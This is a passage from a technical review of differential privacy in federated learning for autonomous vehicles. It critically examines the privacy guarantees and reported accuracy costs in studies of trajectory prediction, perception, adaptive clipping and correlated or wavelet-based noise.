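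Neither paper adds DP noise. "Privacy-preserving" in the title of the 2023 paper means only that the raw recordings stay in the vehicle. The server still receives each selected vehicle's complete, unclipped model. Choosing vehicles by their data would also complicate a later switch to DP. To rank vehicles, the server needs each one's average loss, uncertainty or complexity score, which Xie and colleagues calculate from left turns, speed, distance to junctions and the number of road users nearby. Each of these values reveals something about where the vehicle has been, so each would need its own noise. The server would also lose the usual privacy benefit of sampling, because the standard calculation assumes that selection does not depend on the data.

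By a rough calculation, client-level DP would make the task much harder. Suppose the server selects ten of the 100 vehicles at random in each of 250 rounds and adds central noise with σ = 1. The total ε is then somewhat above 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a network with 500,000 parameters, the noise in each averaged update would be about 70 times as long as the longest possible update. The 4.5-centimetre loss in accuracy therefore occurs before any formal protection is added, and it can't be used to estimate how much more DP would add.

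Sending fewer parameters would reduce the total noise. Travagliati and Merani used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon with more than 121 million parameters, to predict pedestrians' paths. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices, so each of the 20 simulated vehicles sent only about 2 million parameters. The ADE was just under 0.59 metres, about one centimetre worse than with central training. They added no DP noise either, but with the same clipping bound and noise multiplier, the noise vector for 2 million parameters would be about one-eighth as long as for 121 million.

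### Noise in a system with a reputation score

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) add noise in *Reputation-Driven Asynchronous Federated Learning for Enhanced Trajectory Prediction With Blockchain* and report that it improves predictions. They used NGSIM, which contains trajectories that overhead cameras recorded on two American highways, and ApolloScape, which contains city traffic that one car recorded during rush hour, so the vehicles in the federation are simulated. On NGSIM, the model receives three seconds of movement and predicts the next five.

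Each vehicle represents the traffic around it as a graph, with road users as nodes and their interactions as edges, and trains a local model on it. Besides adding noise, the system avoids redundant data by rejecting new graphs that are more than 80% similar to existing ones. It also gives each vehicle a reputation based on its past exchanges, ratings from neighbouring vehicles, and how closely its trajectories match those of other vehicles in speed, position and direction. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then sorts the vehicles into high- and low-reputation groups, and the combined model gives the high-reputation group more weight. A blockchain, a shared log that participants can check, records the exchanges.

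Before a vehicle shares its local model m, it adds Laplace noise:

m̂ = m + Laplace(s/ε),

where s is the sensitivity, the largest change that the protected data can cause in m. Chen and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0. They plot the resulting errors and describe the curves, but the text gives no error for any individual ε. On ApolloScape, accuracy suffered noticeably below ε = 0.3 and was stable from 0.3 upwards. On NGSIM they chose ε = 0.4, and they attribute the need for a slightly higher value to the larger number of vehicles and the more complex traffic. A larger fleet would normally tolerate more noise per vehicle, so if the explanation is right, the harder task must have outweighed that advantage.

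### Why ε = 0.4 is not a guarantee here

An ε of 0.4 would be strong protection if it covered the whole training run. But the formula guarantees privacy only if s is a true upper limit, and Chen and colleagues give no value for s and do not clip the trajectory model or its updates. Their experimental settings include a "clipping range" of 0.2 and a maximum gradient norm of 0.5, but both apply to the PPO algorithm that groups the vehicles.

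The accuracy results also suggest that s was far too small to cover a whole model. Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes to all parameters, so a model with 100,000 parameters and updates clipped to length 1 would need noise with a scale of about 790 on every parameter at ε = 0.4. Even with a clipping bound of 0.001, the scale would be about 0.8, several times larger than a typical weight in a network with 64 units per layer. A model with that much noise could hardly predict anything, so the good accuracy at ε = 0.4 probably means that the noise was calibrated to something much smaller, such as the change in a single parameter.

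The stated ε also covers only one release. Chen and colleagues run the DP module every 30 iterations but do not count the privacy loss over repeated releases. By simple addition, 25 releases at ε = 0.4 give a total ε of 10. The paper also doesn't explain what vehicles share between runs. If they exchange models without noise, the total has no finite limit.

In the printed algorithm, a vehicle broadcasts the noisy model m̂ but then adds the parameters of the original model m to the log that vehicles pass on to their neighbours. The leader of the round builds the global model from this log. Elsewhere the text describes the logged model as the noisy one, so the algorithm may contain a printing error. If the software follows the printed version, it publishes the unprotected parameters, and much of the noise may never reach the global model. This would explain why the noise reduces accuracy so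 little.

It is also unclear what the noise is added to. The formula adds it to the model, while the sentence before the formula describes adding it to the vehicle's local training data. Chen and colleagues list protecting reputation values among their contributions but give no noise formula for them, even though these values come directly from the vehicles' trajectories.

### Better predictions with the DP module

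Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and measured the ADE on ApolloScape. The error rose when they removed the PPO grouping, the federated training or the DP module, and when they gave priority to vehicles with a low reputation. They attribute the DP result to DP's ability to "filter out abnormal data".

The paper's test of different ε values does not fit this explanation. If noise improved predictions, the error should rise as ε increases and the noise shrinks. Instead, the error fell up to ε = 0.3 and then stayed stable. At ε = 1.0 the noise is less than a third as large as at 0.3, so the system is already closer to having no noise. If removing the remaining noise then makes predictions clearly worse, either something else also changed or the difference arose by chance.

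The similarity filter may explain the difference between the results with and without DP. Chen and colleagues describe this filter alongside the DP mechanism, as a retrieval step that selects vehicles without anomalous data and with little redundancy. They do not state whether the version "without DP" keeps it. They also did not test the filter without noise or the noise without the filter, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They did test the grouping by reputation separately, but only as a whole.

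Similarly, running the DP module every ten iterations gave better predictions than running it every 50, although more frequent noise should do more harm. Vehicles may also exchange models each time the module runs, and in a separate test Chen and colleagues found that combining models more often improved accuracy. The benefit could therefore come from the exchange, with the noise doing too little harm to notice.

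Their comparison with other methods doesn't settle the matter either. On ApolloScape, the complete system had an 11.2% lower ADE and a 10.2% lower FDE than GRIP, an earlier graph-based predictor. But the system builds on GRIP++, GRIP's improved successor, so some of the advantage may come from the better starting model. GRIP++ appears in a few plotted example scenes but is not among the seven methods in the numerical comparison. Including a GRIP++ model trained centrally on the same data would have shown how much federation and noise together reduce accuracy.

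### Vehicles with bad data

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the DP module protects the model from faulty vehicles. In each iteration, they introduced anomalies into the data of randomly chosen vehicles. With the DP module, the number of faulty vehicles had no significant effect on the ADE. Without it, the ADE varied and, to the researchers' surprise, sometimes fell as the number of faulty vehicles increased.

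Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in error to the PPO grouping, which gives unreliable vehicles less weight. That could explain why bad vehicles do little harm, but not why more of them would improve predictions, since ignoring a bad vehicle can at best leave the model as good as it would be without that vehicle. More likely, the error varies randomly between runs by at least as much as the altered data change it. Chen and colleagues mention no repeated runs that would show the size of this variation. An experiment can't show that a defence works if the attack does not reliably do damage.

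Adding noise also doesn't help the system identify a bad vehicle. Suppose the system averages the models of n vehicles, and one faulty vehicle's parameters are wrong by b. The average is then wrong by b/n. If every vehicle adds noise with mean zero, the expected error is still b/n, and the noise adds random error to it. Clipping could limit b, so it is a plausible defence in other systems, but this system doesn't clip the shared models. Any real protection is more likely to come from the similarity filter and the reputation score, which examine the data.

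Even these parts may not handle every fault. The filter rejects graphs that resemble existing ones, so it is suited to finding duplicates but could let an anomalous trajectory through because it is unusual. The reputation score, by contrast, is higher for vehicles whose trajectories resemble those of others. It could reduce the influence of a broken sensor, but also that of a working car in an unusual situation.

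A clearer test would keep the filter and the grouping in every run and vary only whether noise is added. It would repeat each setup with several random seeds and use an attack that does measurable damage.

### When noise can appear to help

The expected effect of noise on a trained model follows from a short calculation. At a minimum of the loss, small changes to the parameters raise the loss in proportion to its curvature. Laplace noise with scale s/ε has variance 2(s/ε)², so the expected loss rises by about

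(s/ε)² · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d),

where hᵢ is the curvature along parameter i, and none of these values is negative at a minimum. Reducing ε from 1.0 to 0.3 makes the increase about 11 times larger, and reducing it to 0.1 multiplies it by another nine. This fits the pattern that Chen and colleagues describe on ApolloScape, where the damage was hard to see above ε = 0.3 and obvious below it.

The calculation applies to the loss on the training data. Noise during training can help a model that would otherwise memorise its training data do better on new data. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, works in a similar way. But Chen and colleagues already use dropout with a probability of 0.5, so additional noise probably has less overfitting to correct. To show that DP noise helps in this way, they would have to compare it with a noise-free model whose dropout and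 training time were tuned as carefully.

In this system, a vehicle that receives a noisy model continues training it on its own data, which can also hide the effect of the noise by repairing much of the damage before anyone measures the error. This further training can make the loss of accuracy small, but it doesn't explain why a model trained with noise would be more accurate than one trained without it.

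Buchholz and colleagues trained models to generate artificial trajectories rather than predict real ones. They built a module that compresses information about real trajectories, clips it and adds DP noise, and found that it could make training more stable. The improvement was greatest on smaller datasets and for generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other and are often unstable. The compression or clipping may have caused the improvement, so it does not show that the noise was useful.

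Buchholz and colleagues found that using DP-SGD with a total ε of 10 substantially reduced the quality of the generated trajectories. They consider the loss too large for most practical uses, especially with small datasets, even though the guarantee covered only single trajectories, not everything one person contributed.

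## Detecting lanes and objects

The camera images used to train lane and object detection models show faces, number plates and the places a driver visits, so these models are another candidate for federated training with DP. Alshammari, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) report in *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that accuracy on camera images rose from 81.5% after 20 rounds to 88.7% after 70, with only minor losses from DP. However, their paper has no comparison that would measure those losses.

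### Segmentation and mean intersection over union

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, lane marking or pedestrian. The simplest score is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly, but large classes dominate it. If lane markings cover 1,000 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 image and the rest is road, a model that labels every pixel as road is 98.5% accurate without detecting any lane markings.

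Researchers therefore also report intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. If the model marks 1,000 pixels as lane and 800 of them are among the 1,000 true ones, the IoU is 800/1,200, or 0.67. Mean IoU is the plain average over all classes, so lane markings count as much as road. The model that found no lane has a mean IoU of 0.49.

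### Two different models

Alshammari and colleagues took their images from a Lyft and Udacity competition and from CARLA, a driving simulator. One dataset holds ordinary camera images, and the other holds segmentation images, in which each pixel's value marks its class. Each dataset has 400 images, 20 for each of 20 classes, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Ten simulated vehicles share the 280 training images, or 28 each if the split is even.

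In the first phase, they trained a network centrally. It combines UNet, which compresses an image and then expands it to label each pixel, with ResNet34, a 34-layer image network. In the second phase, they used federated training with ten clients. The text describes the same architecture in both phases, but the parameter tables for the second list a much smaller network. That network has three convolutional layers and about 1.9 million parameters, and it outputs a single class for the whole image.

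The results with DP are consistent with the smaller network. Test accuracy was 35.83% on camera images (43 of 120) and 17.50% on segmentation images (21 of 120). Training accuracy was 43.21% (121 of 280) and 23.93% (67 of 280), respectively. These accuracies are evidently calculated over images, not pixels. A classifier that labels whole images can't show where a lane is, and it has no mean IoU in the usual sense.

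The mean IoU of the central model is also uncertain. The paper gives values between 0.75 and 0.784, but the scores it lists for 13 classes, from 0.30 for poles to 0.85 for roads, average 0.54.

### Accuracy between 17.5% and 98%

The federated results differ widely from one part of the paper to another:

| Part of the paper | Rounds | Camera images (%) | Segmentation images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
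| Abstract | 20 → 70 | 81.5 → 88.7 | 79.3 → 86.9 |
| Conclusion | 20 → 70 | 88.7 → 92.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| Training curves | 20 → 70 | 98 → 98 | 85 → 95 |
| Test results with DP | Not given | 35.8 | 17.5 |

The abstract reports 88.7% after 70 rounds, but the conclusion reports it after 20. The bigger discrepancy is between the first three rows and the last. Random guessing among 20 classes would give 5% accuracy, so the model with DP had learned only a little. Its loss on camera images fell just from 3.1 to 2.6, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 20 classes has a loss of 3.0.

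The difference between 98% and 35.8% could be roughly the accuracy lost to DP, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this. The parameter tables list ε = 0.1 for the federated model in general, and it is unclear whether the training curves come from runs without noise. The curves may also show accuracy on different images.

Two tests of different privacy levels also gave conflicting results. In one, accuracy rises from 86.5% at ε = 0.1 to 88.0% at 0.5 and 89.2% at 1.0, as expected when there is less noise. In the other, it falls from 31% at ε = 0.1 to 22% at ε = 1.0. That test used 120 images, so the fall amounts to about 11 images and could be chance. The difference between the two tests at ε = 0.1, 86.5% against 31%, is too large to be chance.

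### An ε without a clipping bound

Each vehicle trains the model, adds noise to its parameters w and uploads the result:

w̃ = w + N(0, σ²).

The server then averages the uploads, so this is local DP. The paper gives ε = 0.1 but no δ, σ or clipping bound. Without a clipping bound, no fixed σ guarantees a finite ε. The researchers used TensorFlow Privacy, which can clip gradients, but the formula has no clipping step. The paper also doesn't specify whether ε = 0.1 covers one round or all 70.

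Suppose each vehicle clipped its whole update to length C, and the noise had to hide one vehicle's participation in a single round at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The exact formula for Gaussian noise then gives noise of about 31 times C on every parameter. For a network of this size, the noise in the average of ten updates would be some 13,000 times as long as the longest possible average update. Even along the direction in which the model should move, the noise would be about ten times the largest possible signal. Useful training would be impossible with this much noise, so the noise behind the 86.5% result must have been far weaker or protected something much smaller than a vehicle.

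### Why more rounds and a central model don't reveal the cost

The rise from 81.5% to 88.7% is between two runs of the same system at different lengths. Whether both runs had noise or neither did, the difference reflects longer training and does not measure the accuracy lost to DP. Accuracy can rise over the rounds and still end far below what the same model would have reached without noise.

Other settings changed along with the number of rounds. Clients made five passes over their data per round in the 20-round run and 20 in the 70-round run, and the batch size rose from 32 to 128. The number of samples per round fell from 14 to 4. In every run, the samples per round times the number of rounds equals 280, the size of the training set, which suggests that each image was used in only one round. If so, the 70-round run made four times as many passes over each image as the 20-round run. The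 example pictures do not isolate the effect of the number of rounds either, because they show the first five images of the dataset for 20 rounds, the middle five for 40 and the last five for 70.

More rounds also use more privacy budget. With the same noise in each round and every vehicle taking part, μ is 1.87 times as large after 70 rounds as after 20. To keep the same total guarantee, the longer run would need 1.87 times as much noise per round. Part of any accuracy gain from the longer run may therefore come from weaker privacy.

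Comparing the private federated model with the central one is no better. If both used the same network, the gap in accuracy A would have three parts:

A(central) − A(private) = [A(central) − A(federated)] + [A(federated) − A(clipped)] + [A(clipped) − A(clipped and noisy)].

Only the last two are accuracy losses from DP. The first is the effect of federation, which can also improve accuracy. *Argos* (2025), a paper on federated traffic-sign detection, cites a federated detector that did better in heavy snow than a centrally trained one. Alshammari and colleagues compare central and federated models that also use different networks and, apparently, perform different tasks. Their conclusion reports 93.5% for the central model and 92.8% for the federated one, but another passage says the federated model is about 5% ahead. Neither comparison shows how much accuracy was lost to the noise.

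### Other studies of perception

Federated perception research often compares federated training with central training and leaves DP out. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) is a careful example that uses drones to study object detection, which puts a box around each object instead of labelling pixels. The study trained several small versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, on four nodes with different kinds of images, and tested single-drone, central and federated training under the same protocol. Federated training was consistently better than training on one drone and close to central training. That comparison measures the first bracket in the formula above. Repeating the federated run with clipping, and again with noise added, would measure the other two.

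Traffic signs are a useful test case because the signs a vehicle has seen reveal where it drives. A vehicle with many animal-crossing signs in its data, for example, probably drives in the countryside. Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, studied a training method in which each vehicle also reports how much each parameter changed during a short trial run. The server uses these reports to guide later updates. From the reports alone, a malicious server could infer with 50% to 84% accuracy, depending on the setup, which classes of sign a vehicle had in its data.

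Yuca and colleagues prevent this with cryptography. Each vehicle splits its report and its update into three shares, and three servers compute the totals without seeing any single vehicle's values. Accuracy on German and Belgian signs was comparable to that of the unprotected method, as expected, since the servers compute essentially the same averages. In the default setup, some of the protocols tested tolerate only one dishonest server. The servers also release the averaged model and the averaged report without noise, so the result is not evidence that little accuracy would be lost with DP. DP would also require separate noise for the reports.

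In *RoadFed*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) add noise earlier. Phones, cars and traffic cameras apply local DP to pictures and short texts about hazards such as fallen trees, then send them to roadside servers, which are the clients in the federated training. No later computation on a noisy report can weaken its DP guarantee, so additional training rounds cause no further privacy loss. But the noise has to hide the content of an entire picture and text, and Yuan and colleagues name high-dimensional data as the main difficulty for such methods. The matching baseline would be the same detector trained on the same reports without noise.

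In Sweden, the research institute RISE and the driving-software company Zenseact are working on detecting road hazards with real vehicles. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, from November 2026, introduces a joint research paper on training detectors across cars without moving images to a data centre, and on passing knowledge from one generation of cars to the next. In their project on the same questions, described in RISE's *DREAM*, the two organisations plan to learn mainly from unlabelled data, compress the updates and collect a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles. That description does not include DP among the methods, but RISE's *Master's thesis; Scalable Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving with Self-Supervision*, a 2025 call for students to be supervised jointly with Zenseact, lists it as a research aim. None of these plans gives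 a figure for how much accuracy is lost with DP.

A comparison with and without DP exists for a related task, detecting intrusions into connected vehicles. *FedSecureFormer* (2025) reports an accuracy loss of 4.04% against federated training without DP. Accuracy with DP was 82.7%, with a clipping bound of 5, noise of 0.001, ε = 6.329 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The reported noise and ε are inconsistent. If 0.001 is the noise multiplier, a single step without sampling has an ε of about 500,000. Random sampling can't reduce this to 6.329, because noise this weak hides almost nothing about a record in any step that uses it. The paper also reports that performance dropped significantly once the multiplier exceeded 0.5, which is closer to the range where a single-digit ε becomes possible. The 4.04% loss is probably the effect of clipping with almost no noise.

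### What a perception study has to report

A reader can work out the cost of DP only if the study contains the right runs and enough detail to check the guarantee. Gül and colleagues had at least the first of these for driver monitoring, with and without DP-SGD on the same network. For perception, the minimum would be:

| What to report | Why it matters | In Alshammari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
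| The same federated model without DP | Gives the total cost of DP | Not identified |
| A run with clipping but no noise | Separates the two causes | No |
| Clipping bound, noise multiplier, clients per round, steps and rounds | Lets others recompute ε | Ten clients and the number of rounds |
| Total ε and δ, and the unit of privacy | Shows what protection the lost accuracy bought | ε = 0.1 only |
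| Where the noise enters and which uploaded values it covers | Shows whom drivers have to trust | Each client adds noise to its parameters |
| IoU for each class, on drives absent from training | Shows losses that an average hides, such as those on rare classes | Class scores for the central model only |
| Several random seeds | Separates a real loss from chance | No |

The noise-free model also needs the same layers as the private one, or the effect of different layers on accuracy will be mistaken for an effect of privacy. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using averages over the whole batch. One image then affects the gradients of the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that image's influence. Engineers therefore usually switch to another kind of normalisation before applying DP-SGD. This switch can itself change accuracy, particularly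 in driving. Fantauzzo, Fanì and colleagues (2022) found in *FedDrive* that handling normalisation statistics correctly was crucial for federated segmentation.

Each version also needs its own tuning, because the best learning rate usually changes when noise is added. The test set has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. At an accuracy of 88%, two models tested on separate sets of 120 images would differ by about four percentage points by chance, more than the whole range of accuracies from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1.0 in the first of the two privacy tests above. Detecting a loss of two points would take roughly 2,100 images per model, or fewer if both models label the same images. For segmentation, the number of separate scenes matters more than the number of pixels, because a model that misjudges one pixel of a wet road tends to misjudge the neighbouring pixels.

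## Adaptive clipping and correlated noise in vehicle networks

A clipping bound that suits a fleet in one round can be wrong a hundred rounds later, because the length of an update depends on how much data a vehicle holds, how long it trains and how far the model is from a good solution. The group of vehicles taking part also changes. *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports a simulation of moving vehicles with imperfect radio links in which only 52% to 56% of the vehicles received the current model.

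Suppose the clipping bound is fixed at C = 1. Early in training, clipping shortens a vehicle's update of length 5 by four-fifths. Late in training, when typical updates have length 0.1, the server still adds noise scaled to C, which is ten times as much as a bound of 0.1 would need for the same privacy guarantee.

### A bound that follows the median

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, let the bound follow the updates. The engineer chooses a target γ, the share of updates that should be no longer than the bound. With γ = 0.5, the bound tracks the median. Each client sends its clipped update and one extra bit, which is 1 if the update was within the bound and 0 if it was too long. (Some routing systems send only single bits, but here the bit accompanies a full update.) The server adds noise to the count of ones, divides by the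 number of clients to get a share b̃, and sets

C ← C · exp(−η(b̃ − γ)),

with a step size of η = 0.2.

Suppose the bound C is 1 and 30 of 100 vehicles report that their updates were within it. If noise raises the count to 34, b̃ is 0.34 and the new bound is exp(−0.2 × (0.34 − 0.5)), or about 1.03. If every update is too long, C grows by about 10% per round, or tenfold in 23 rounds. The bound can follow gradual changes, but if a snowstorm suddenly made all updates five times longer, the bound would need at least 16 rounds to catch up.

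The count comes from private data, so it uses privacy budget. Without noise, a jump in the bound could reveal that certain vehicles had unusual updates. Andrew and colleagues treat the bits as part of the same Gaussian release as the updates. To keep an overall noise multiplier of σ, the server has to raise the multiplier on the updates to

σ_u = (1/σ² − 1/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise on the count. They recommend setting σ_b to one-twentieth of the number of clients. With 100 clients and σ = 1, the updates need only 0.5% more noise. With 20 clients they need 15% more, and with ten the formula divides by zero because the bits alone use the whole budget. A small fleet therefore needs a noisier count and has to accept a less accurate bound.

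Andrew and colleagues compared the median with the best of five fixed bounds on six tasks. The results were practically the same on five. On the sixth, predicting the tags of questions on a programming website, the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed bound scored 56.1. The main benefit of the median is that engineers no longer have to search for a bound. Useful bounds ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks, and searching on private data would use some of the privacy budget.

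Adaptive clipping can fail. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that a German keyboard model trained with it made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

### Other ways to set the bound

Lowering the clipping threshold C reduces the noise without changing the privacy guarantee, whereas lowering the noise multiplier σ weakens the guarantee. If the noise is fixed, raising C also weakens the guarantee. This is the case in *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), where the noise comes from the radio channel.

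*PAC-DP* (2026) chooses the clipping bound without using any privacy budget. It simulates training on public or synthetic data and fits a curve that gives the best bound for each ε. How well this works depends on how closely the substitute data match the fleet's. *DP-LAC* (2026) uses some of the budget to build a noisy histogram of the bounds that suit each client, then starts training from the most common one.

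A third option is to measure updates that already contain noise, since later calculations on them cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. *Adap DP-FL* (2022) bases each client's clipping bound on the length of its noisy gradients in the previous round. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of updates that clients computed from noisy gradients.

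This saves privacy budget, but the server may end up measuring the noise instead of the signal. After E local steps with learning rate λ, the noise in an update with d parameters has a norm of about λσC√(dE), where C is the current clipping bound. If the noise outweighs the signal, the new bound is about C multiplied by λσ√(dE). With a million parameters, ten steps, σ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the bound grows about 32-fold every round. With λ = 0.0001, it shrinks by about two-thirds every round until it reaches its minimum. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy on three datasets of small photographs, so their settings presumably avoided both extremes. However, their clients also upload a score measured on private validation data, and they don't mention adding noise when they describe that score.

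### Moving vehicles and traffic events

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Mobility on Differentially Private Federated Learning*, applied the quantile method to a simulated vehicle network. They report that DP reduced accuracy by 2.96% to 3.26% on average with their approach, and by 42.97% with conventional federated learning. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, with data divided by writer, so only the clients' movement resembles driving.

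The simulation placed 750 vehicles in one square kilometre for an hour and assumed that all of them stayed connected. In normal traffic, vehicles moved in convoy-like groups. In the second scenario, they moved independently at 5 to 20 metres per second, and short-lived events such as accidents appeared at random places. Vehicles recorded data about an event only if they entered its area, and they deleted the data after a while or when they drove away.

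Kim and Lee compared two ways of choosing vehicles. The conventional method picks them at random. In the mobility-based method, vehicles report their location, movement and training conditions, and the coordinator picks those with useful data. The values marked "about" in the table were calculated from the percentages Kim and Lee report.

| Scenario | Choice of vehicles | Accuracy without DP (%) | Accuracy with DP (%) | Relative loss (%) |
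|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | Random | 80.07 | about 77.3 | about 3.4 |
| Normal traffic | By useful data | 82.86 | 80.28 | 3.11 |
| Traffic events | Random | 73.17 | 41.73 | 42.97 |
| Traffic events | By useful data | 82.26 | about 79.8 | 2.96 |

The 3.26% figure is the average of both methods in normal traffic, where the conventional method did almost as well as the other. The 42.97% figure is a relative loss from a single comparison, in which accuracy fell by 31 percentage points.

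Kim and Lee conclude that adaptive clipping is more useful than earlier methods, but they don't report a run with a fixed bound. They describe adaptive clipping for both ways of choosing vehicles, so it can't explain the difference between the two. The choice of vehicles is a better explanation. If only two of 36 selected vehicles have data about an event, they can move the average by at most 0.056C, while noise with σ = 1.6 has a standard deviation of 0.044C in the same direction.

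### Whether both losses have the same guarantee

Kim and Lee report a δ of 2, which is impossible for a probability, so they have probably swapped the symbols and mean ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This fits their final settings of 36 vehicles per round, σ = 1.6 and 200 training steps, which give a total ε of about 2 if each step is one round and the coordinator picks vehicles at random.

The results tables, however, label the private models σ = 0.5, the value from preliminary runs with ten vehicles. The noise in the average is similar in both cases, at 0.05C and 0.044C per parameter, so accuracy should be similar. But ten vehicles with σ = 0.5 give a different privacy guarantee, with an ε of roughly 10, and readers cannot tell which guarantee applies to the reported accuracy.

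Even with the same σ, the two methods would not offer equal privacy. An ε of 2 depends on random selection, but the mobility-based method deliberately picks vehicles that have seen an event, and it may pick the same ones repeatedly. A vehicle picked this way in 20 of the 200 rounds has an ε of about 15. The vehicle also reports its location and movement to the coordinator, and Kim and Lee do not describe adding noise to these reports. The loss of 2.96% therefore comes with a weaker privacy guarantee than the loss of 42.97%.

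The study includes the clipping bit in its privacy accounting, since it uses the noise formula from Andrew and colleagues, but it doesn't report how much noise it adds to the count of these bits. With the value Andrew and colleagues recommend and 36 vehicles, the noise multiplier on the updates would have to rise from 1.6 to about 1.79.

The label "local DP" is less accurate, because in the printed algorithm vehicles send clipped updates without noise and the coordinator adds noise to the sum, which is central DP. If each of the 36 vehicles added its own noise with the same σ, the noise in the average would be six times as large, and the losses in the table would probably be much higher.

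Kim and Lee also tested an attack that infers whether data were in the training set, with a success rate of 0.5 equivalent to guessing. In normal traffic, DP reduced the rate from 0.77 to 0.68 with random selection and from 0.75 to 0.64 with the mobility-based method. Even a rate close to 0.5 would not prove that ε is small. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) studied how a server can identify clients from motion-sensor updates, and found noise levels that worked well against its attacks but gave only loose formal guarantees.

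### Noise for correlated records

*Personalized Federated Learning Scheme for Autonomous Driving Based on Correlated Differential Privacy* (Tian, Shi et al., 2024) addresses the privacy risk from correlated driving data. A car's speed readings from two successive seconds are nearly identical, so an attacker can estimate one from the other. "Correlated" in the title refers to the data. Adding noise that is correlated across training rounds is a separate technique, which engineers have used for phone keyboards.

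The method builds on Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2015), in *Correlated differential privacy*, who point out that records in real data are rarely independent. Tian and colleagues give each pair of records a correlation γᵢⱼ between −1 and 1 and ignore values below a threshold. The sensitivity of record i is then

CSᵢ = Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · Δⱼ,

where Δⱼ is the change in the result when record j is removed. The system adds Laplace noise with a scale equal to the largest CSᵢ divided by ε. Suppose each record can change a result by 1, and one record has correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with two others. Counting its correlation of 1 with itself, its sensitivity is 2.4. Ordinary DP would use 1, and a cruder method that multiplies by the number of related records would use 3. Correlated DP thus saves noise only against the cruder method, and only if the estimated correlations are right.

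Tian and colleagues write that most work on DP assumes unrelated data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) disputes that DP needs this assumption and cites Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, who called such statements false. DP limits how much one unit of data can change the output, whatever the other units contain. Correlation does affect what an attacker can learn from the remaining data. If all the related readings come from one car, client-level DP already hides them together, but correlations between cars are harder to handle. *Local Differential Privacy for correlated location data release in ITS* finds that they can weaken the protection of location data even when each user adds noise independently.

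The scheme also lets users reduce the noise by leaving some data unprotected. It sorts data into groups by strength of correlation, and each user chooses how many groups receive noise, starting with the most correlated. A user with low privacy requirements might protect only two of four groups. The other two then have no finite ε, even though a weakly correlated record, such as a single visit to a clinic, can be the most sensitive.

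Tian and colleagues report no model accuracy and no value of ε. They report "data utility", which they don't define precisely. It falls from 90% to nearly 70% when about 20% of the data are protected, and to 23% when almost half are. In their example, the protected speed readings are much lower than the originals and fall further as protection increases. Zero-mean Laplace noise would raise readings as often as it lowers them, so some other processing must be involved. The printed training algorithm contains no noise step. The study therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a driving model loses with correlated DP.

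### Wavelet-based noise

*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Ranaweera, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way to reduce noise without changing ε and δ. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each pair of numbers with their mean and half their difference. For example, the pair (4, 8) becomes 6 and −2, and adding and subtracting these restores 4 and 8. The transform then repeats this on the means until only one remains.

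The client or the server adds Gaussian noise to these coefficients instead of to the parameters, and then reverses the transform. Each coefficient's noise has the usual standard deviation divided by a weight, which is 2 for differences between neighbouring numbers, 4 at the next level, and so on. The weight for the overall mean is the number of parameters.

The experiments used 100 clients and standard image datasets. On small colour photographs, the method beat DP-SGD by 6.4% at ε = 24.5 and by 9.1% at ε = 4.75. With client-level noise, it beat ordinary DP-FedAvg by 6.0% to 16.3%. Ranaweera and colleagues set the clipping bound from public data, which uses no privacy budget. They tested only clients with similar data, whereas data would vary more across a fleet of vehicles.

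These gains would be valuable if the guarantee stayed the same, but it probably doesn't, as a model with two parameters shows. Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise of σC to each parameter, so the privacy parameter μ for one step is 1/σ. The wavelet algorithm, as printed, clips the two coefficients to a joint length of C and adds noise of σC/2 to each. One image can still change the mean by C, so μ is 2/σ. Doubling σ restores the guarantee, but it also makes the algorithm identical to ordinary DP-SGD with a bound of √2·C. With a million parameters, the overall mean gets a millionth of the usual noise, although one image can still change it by C.

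The text also mentions a separate clipping bound for each level. Shrinking these bounds along with the noise could restore the guarantee, but the algorithm uses a single bound. The privacy proof doesn't resolve this problem, because it sets the variance of the final noise equal to that of the ordinary method. The parameters would then receive as much noise as before, and it is unclear why accuracy should improve.

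In the experiments, the wavelet method's improvement grew with the nominal noise, as expected if the method simply added less noise. A control run of ordinary DP-SGD could test this, with σ lowered until each parameter receives as much noise as in the wavelet method. If the two were equally accurate, the gain would come from weaker privacy.

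## Learning routes from one-bit private updates

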